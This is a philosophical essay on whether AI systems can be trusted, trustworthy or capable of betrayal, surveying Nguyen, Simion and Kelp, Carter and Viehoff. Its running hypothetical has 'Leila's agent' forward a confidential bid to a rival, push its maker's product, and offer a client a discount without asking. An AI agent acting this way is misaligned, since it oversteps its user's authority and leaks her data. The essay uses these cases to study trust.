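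We can feel something similar about things outside our bodies if we have built them closely enough into what we do. Nguyen calls this outlook the integrative stance, to distinguish it from Holton's participant stance. It explains why he would only be annoyed if a bookshelf collapsed but would react much more sharply if his car's steering failed. It also explains why people can speak of treachery after an earthquake. Farmers whose crops fail don't usually say the weather betrayed them, because they never treated it as part of themselves.

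Nguyen says that he isn't trying to show that objects betray us in just the way people do, or that they deserve moral criticism. His example of the colleague who walks past at five to noon helps to show how large the difference is. Suppose the lecturer now gets up at the sound of her footsteps without thinking, as if at an alarm clock. The footsteps have become as much a part of the lecturer's day as any phone. If the colleague stays at home, the lecturer may be badly disoriented, but has no complaint against her. Now suppose instead that she has promised to knock, just once, and that the lecturer has doubts and sets an alarm as well. The lecturer has hardly made her part of a routine, but does have a complaint if she forgets.

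So the shock depends on integration and the complaint on the promise. We may use one word for both because they often occur together, as when a husband of twenty years turns out to have been lying.

Nguyen could answer that a broken commitment isn't enough for betrayal either. When his university's payroll staff let him down, he may be furious, but he doesn't feel betrayed, because they aren't close to him. This shows that "betrayal" is a strong word that suits close relationships. The staff's failure still differs from the rope's, since the staff owe him an explanation. It seems better to keep "alienation" for objects, and Nguyen would lose little, as he says he cares more about the attitude than the word. But then we can't conclude from his account that Leila's agent betrayed her when it forwarded her confidential bid to a rival, though we can explain why she might feel as if she had sent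 it herself.

### What a system is for

Leila may also want to know whether her agent deserves to go unquestioned. Simion and Kelp's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023) offers an account of trustworthiness meant to cover AI systems. Governments and companies had already published many lists of what makes AI trustworthy. One such list, from an expert group set up by the European Commission, has seven requirements, including transparency, privacy and accountability. Simion and Kelp object that these lists don't explain why some properties belong on them and others don't.

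They hold that to be trustworthy in some matter is to be disposed to fulfil one's obligations in that matter, and that a stronger disposition makes one more trustworthy. Someone is trustworthy without qualification if she is close enough to maximally trustworthy in all the matters that count in the context. If parents call George a trustworthy babysitter, the context determines which tasks count, such as feeding the children and watching them, and how dependable he has to be at each.

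Simion and Kelp hold that an AI system's obligations come from its functions, which can be of two kinds. A *design function* is what a thing's makers intended it to do. An *etiological function* comes from the thing's history. Hearts exist today partly because pumping blood kept our ancestors alive, so pumping blood is their function, and a heart that doesn't beat at a normal rate is malfunctioning. Cutting is a knife's function in both senses, because its maker intended it to cut and because earlier knives were useful for cutting. When the two kinds of function conflict, they give priority to the etiological one.

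They apply this to a system for diagnosing cancer. Suppose its designers' plan leaves it unable to recognise the most ordinary tumours. It does everything it was designed to do, but systems of this kind still exist because they find tumours, so this one ought to find them too. A system that works as designed and also recognises ordinary tumours meets more of its obligations, and is therefore more trustworthy.

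Simion and Kelp think this case is a problem for Hawley's account. If a machine's commitments come from its design, the two systems keep their commitments equally well. If the first system has further commitments simply because it is a cancer-diagnosis system, those can't come from design, because nobody designed that general kind. Simion and Kelp also object that, on Hawley's account, one can be trustworthy by avoiding commitments, but nobody would call a self-driving car trustworthy if it never committed to taking anyone anywhere. This objection is weaker, because Hawley could reply, as she did about over-cautious people, that trustworthiness is only one of the things we want from the car.

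Simion and Kelp hold that machines can have obligations, which may sound odd. Carter (2023) defends them in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, arguing that the "ought" here is only the one we use when we say that a heart ought to pump blood. Another commentator, Dong-yong Choi, asked why having a function should create an obligation to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that it doesn't do so in every situation. A car's navigation device that nobody ever installs fails to guide anyone, but it violates no obligation, because it ought to guide people only when it is working normally in normal conditions. This reply limits when the obligation applies but doesn't explain why a function creates one.

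Kelp and Simion's wide use of "obligation" matters most when they discuss betrayal. Fei Song objects that their account implies that AI systems can betray us. Kelp and Simion answer that this may not be so strange. They use Hawley's case of the colleague's lunch to suggest that betrayal differs from disappointment only in that the failed expectation was normative. If so, an AI system can betray us, because there are norms about how it ought to work.

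By this reasoning, a washing machine could betray us too. There are norms about how it should spin, but if it doesn't meet them, we complain to the shop. A norm about how a thing should work doesn't give anyone a claim against the thing. Kelp and Simion give a safer reply in a footnote. They note that the official motto of the United States is "In God we trust", and that people who trust God needn't think God might betray them. If that is right, the possibility of betrayal isn't essential to trust, and Kelp and Simion don't have to show that machines can betray us.

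### Good at the wrong thing

Carter finds the account promising but thinks it has trouble with systems unlike the one that diagnoses cancer. YouTube's recommender system exists to keep people watching so that YouTube can earn money from advertising. Researchers have found that it recommends a disproportionate amount of conspiratorial material. If the system's history gives it the function of keeping people watching, then the account implies that it is as trustworthy as it can be while it does so, which Carter regards as plainly the wrong result.

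Simion and Kelp could count only the function of representing the world accurately, as systems do when they find tumours or recognise faces. The recommender would then no longer qualify as trustworthy, but neither would most other AI systems. Carter gives the examples of AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind program that writes code, and the ChatGPT of early 2023, which he described as optimised for fluent conversation even when that made it less accurate. The account could no longer distinguish a useful coding program from the recommender.

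Kelp and Simion agree that they shouldn't restrict the relevant functions in this way. They answer that their account is mainly about being trustworthy *to do* something. They say the recommender is trustworthy to keep people watching, and that this is "entirely as it should be". Jones said something similar about the getaway driver, who is trustworthy to the bank robbers when it comes to driving. But the robbers want him to drive, whereas a viewer who wonders whether she can trust the recommendations isn't wondering whether they will keep her watching.

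Rune Nyrup raised the same worry about functions that work against the truster. He would derive a system's obligations from the norms that ought to govern its role in a social practice. A recommender would then resemble a librarian, who shouldn't mislead readers even if they enjoy being misled. This gives a better verdict on YouTube. But somebody has to work out what the norms for a new role should be, and we can no longer do that by asking why such systems have survived.

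Leila's agent has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Agents like it survive because they save their users time and because they earn money for the companies that sell them. If the agent keeps recommending its maker's expensive scheduling package, it serves the second function at the expense of the first. A natural way to decide which function matters for Leila's trust is to return to Baier and ask what she left in the agent's care, which was her inbox and calendar, not the company's sales.

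### A good record and no explanation

Often not even the people who built an AI system can explain how it reaches its results. Carter mentions one that is better than human experts at predicting from the appearance of a bladder tumour whether the disease will spread. Suppose a hospital has used such a system on ten thousand patients, with excellent results, and a doctor asks whether this record is enough reason to trust it.

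On Simion and Kelp's account, a medical AI system is trustworthy if it has a strong disposition to do what it is for, and a long record is good evidence of that. They don't think such a system has to be explainable to patients, who would understand little of the explanation anyway. A system that scores people's creditworthiness is different, because someone who can't get a mortgage needs to know what to change. Whether a system ought to be explainable therefore depends on what people need from it.

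The record supports the doctor's confidence only in cases like those it contains. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the system might do worse, perhaps because it had relied on some quirk of the old scanner's images. An explanation of how the system works could have warned her of this. It would be valuable because it would help her predict what the system will do, but it wouldn't give the system goodwill or a commitment to her patients. Philosophers who think that trust requires these therefore have no more reason to accept a system with an explanation than one without.

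We don't usually demand such explanations from people either. An experienced doctor may not be able to say how she recognises a dangerous mole, but she may notice that a case is unlike any she has seen and send the patient to somebody else. If the system can't do this, the doctor who uses it has to, and Nguyen's climbers suggest why that is hard. After ten thousand good results, she may be as bored with checking the system as they are with falling. A climber's boredom is safe as long as her ropes stay in the same condition. But the system may be less reliable with a new scanner, and the doctor may have stopped questioning its results before the scanner arrives.

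### Which concept to want

Kelp and Simion also argue that we need an account on which AI systems can be trustworthy. Some systems already diagnose certain cancers better than doctors do, and patients who don't trust them may refuse to use them. This isn't a convincing argument about what trust is, because an account can be useful without being true. But it would be relevant if we were choosing what to mean by "trust".

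Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, asks which concept of trust it would be best to have, and not only which one we already have. Philosophers call this approach conceptual engineering. Viehoff compares it to designing earphones, where the designers begin with specifications for size and sound quality and may revise them if they can't meet them all. He takes his specifications for a concept of trust from what philosophers on both sides already accept. The concept should meet the familiar demands about reliance, betrayal and distrust, and it should also explain how trusting can be rational and how trust helps people to cooperate.

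Viehoff then compares concepts of trust that apply only to agents with wider ones, such as Nguyen's, and thinks that they compete. On Nguyen's account, Kant's neighbours trusted him as soon as they stopped thinking about whether he would appear, which Baier would deny. Some of the people Gordon describes also seem to trust someone while monitoring him, which is hard to reconcile with Nguyen's view of trust as an unquestioning attitude.

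Viehoff thinks that neither concept would have a clear advantage if everyone used the same one and knew which it was. One helps us keep track of who will respond to our dependence, the other of where we have let our guard down, and we need to know both. The first also helps explain cooperation because people are often moved by being trusted, and the second because nobody could carry out a plan with others if she never stopped checking on them.

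Viehoff is less convincing about betrayal. He points out that a teacher whose student misses an online appointment feels only slightly annoyed, while a violinist whose bow fails during a concert may be horrified. So he suggests that the concept of trust really requires surprise at the sudden reversal of a reasonable expectation. But Hawley's example of Judas shows that betrayal needn't come as a surprise. And a student who has promised to come owes the teacher an apology, even if the teacher is only slightly annoyed, whereas the violinist can't expect one from the bow. The narrower concept of trust seems to handle these cases better than Viehoff allows.

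People don't all use the same concept of trust, and they may misunderstand their own. Viehoff takes an example from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. School staff might define a parent as a biological mother or father, but when they write to a child's parents, they write to whoever looks after the child. People may similarly say that they only rely on a chatbot while reacting as if it cared about them. Mark Ryan and Al fear that if we call AI systems trustworthy, we will blame the systems for failures that are the fault of companies. Viehoff replies that we could also prevent this by teaching people a wider definition of trust, so that they stop expecting trusted things to care.

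Viehoff's main argument for a wider concept of trust is about distrust. If only agents can be trusted, only agents can be distrusted. Someone who thinks a recommender system is manipulating her could say she doesn't rely on it, but if she said she distrusted it, the company could tell her she was making a category mistake. Viehoff thinks this would be a serious loss when people more or less have to use technology run by large companies whose aims may differ from theirs. He would rather let people distrust the technology, with the anger the word implies, and accept some risk that others will trust it too easily. He adds that public distrust might push designers to meet higher standards, much as therapeutic trust may push a teenager to behave better.

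Groundless distrust hurts a colleague and may wrong her, but it doesn't wrong a recommender system. We can therefore distrust machines more freely than we distrust people, although we may miss out on some good diagnoses.

But Viehoff admits that it can be useful to resent something even when resentment isn't fitting. The person who feels manipulated can already distrust the company, which, unlike the system, can answer her. A wider concept would help her if distrusting the system made her look more closely at the company, but it would do harm if she became angry with the system and forgot who was running it. Viehoff thinks the first is more likely, but he says the question is partly empirical and the effects are hard to predict.

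### The people behind the system

We could also reserve trust for people and say that trusting an AI system means trusting those who make and run it. Nguyen discusses a view of this kind from Sanford Goldberg, on which the betrayal someone feels when her phone fails is really directed at the manufacturer. Nguyen argues that this account is incomplete, for two reasons. The makers of some learning systems don't understand how those systems work. And a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope considers what has happened to it since she bought it, not whether the manufacturer meant well.

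As Viehoff describes it, Nickel's position lies between these two. For Nickel, a hospital trusts a diagnostic system itself when it gives the system discretion over something valuable and expects both that the system will serve its purpose and that it ought to. If the system fails, Nickel blames its designers. Viehoff objects that if we feel betrayed by the designers, we must have trusted them rather than the system. Yet he ends with some sympathy for Nickel's account, since it keeps normative expectations without restricting trust to human beings.

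His objection may be too quick. Baier's example of the child who goes to post a letter suggests that we can trust one person's judgement and blame someone else when it fails. Suppose the letter belongs to a neighbour. She may trust the boy to bring it home if the mailbox is shut, but if he is very young and leaves it on top, she will blame his parents, because they offered to send him. The comparison isn't perfect, because the boy will grow up and answer for himself, but she can trust him before then.

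Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, holds that an AI system is trustworthy if the technology is reliable and the other agents involved are trustworthy. Kelp and Simion reply that a network can treat some groups unjustly even when everyone in it has goodwill and every machine is reliable. This is a good objection if Song requires only goodwill of the people involved. It is weaker if they must also be competent, since competent people would check for such injustice.

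The view that we trust the makers is hardest to apply when a system does something they didn't foresee. Suppose Leila's agent offers a client ten per cent off for moving his meeting to the afternoon, because this keeps her morning free for drawing. Nobody at the company that built the agent intended or imagined this.

The company isn't excused just because it failed to foresee this choice. Parents trust a school to choose a supply teacher carefully, tell her what she may not do and step in if things go wrong, even though the school doesn't know what she will say in class. Leila can likewise trust the company to test the agent in unfamiliar situations, limit what it can do and warn her about what it handles badly. If the company never tested whether the agent would spend a user's money without asking, it has let her down, even though it didn't predict the discount.

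Suppose the company had done all this well, and no reasonable test would have revealed the fault. If trust in AI is only trust in people, no one has let Leila down. She has had bad luck, like the father whose childminder had a heart attack. Some people will feel that this leaves something out, because the agent did offer the discount, and the offer wasn't an accident in the way a heart attack is. But it is hard to say what she could demand of the agent, apart from wanting it not to happen again. Her client may reasonably hold Leila to the offer, because she let the agent write in her name.

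Leila also can't decide what to leave to the agent by trusting the company alone. If a client's wife has just died, she has to judge whether the agent will write to him tactfully, and the company's honesty is only weak evidence about that. She needs to know how this agent behaves after months of her instructions, as the climber needs to know about her old rope. So trust in makers and operators explains whom Leila can properly blame when the agent makes an unforeseen choice, but it doesn't fully describe her attitude to the agent when she leaves it to work unsupervised.

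### Asking people whether they trust a robot

Viehoff cites studies from 2018 and 2020 by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, in which most people seemed to have no difficulty assessing the trustworthiness of AI agents. Malle and Ullman measure trust on separate scales for competence and for moral qualities. This has an advantage over just asking people how much they trust a robot, since one person might consider whether it breaks down and another whether it would deceive her.

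Their results give some support to Viehoff's reply to Al and Ryan. He reports that people who thought AI agents could be trustworthy were no more likely than others to hold them fully morally responsible. But these studies were done before people began letting AI agents manage their inboxes, and attitudes may be changing. Viehoff also cites 2021 work by Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart, in which young adults were more likely than older people to attribute agency and responsibility to technology that seemed autonomous. In a 2022 study by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues, people seemed more likely to trust an untrustworthy AI agent than an untrustworthy human. This gives reason to doubt that a wider concept of trust will mainly help people to be suspicious.

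Such studies can show that ordinary speakers readily apply "trust" to machines, and which qualities they have in mind. Nguyen collects similar evidence from books, including a trail-running guide's warning not to trust wooden bridges or the ground on either side of them. Kelp and Simion argue that anyone who restricts trust to agents has to explain why so many people are mistaken. One reply is that these people may be using the word correctly in a second sense, like Faulkner's predictive trust, which doesn't imply that anybody could betray them.

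The studies can't show that trust in machines is fitting, because people can have attitudes that aren't fitting, such as resentment toward a ladder. Ratings on a moral scale are particularly hard to interpret. If researchers ask people to rate a robot's sincerity from one to seven, some will circle four because they have to give a number, and others because they think robots can be fairly sincere.

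Adapting the case of the promised knock would be more informative. Researchers could tell half of the participants that a robot usually passes the door at five to noon, and the other half that it had said it would knock. They could then ask whether the robot owes anyone an apology when it doesn't come and, if not, who should apologize. If the promise made no difference to the answers, people would seem to be using "trust" for something close to reliance. A survey to test Viehoff's argument would instead compare people who say they distrust a system with people who say only that they don't rely on it, to see which group is more inclined to hold the company responsible.
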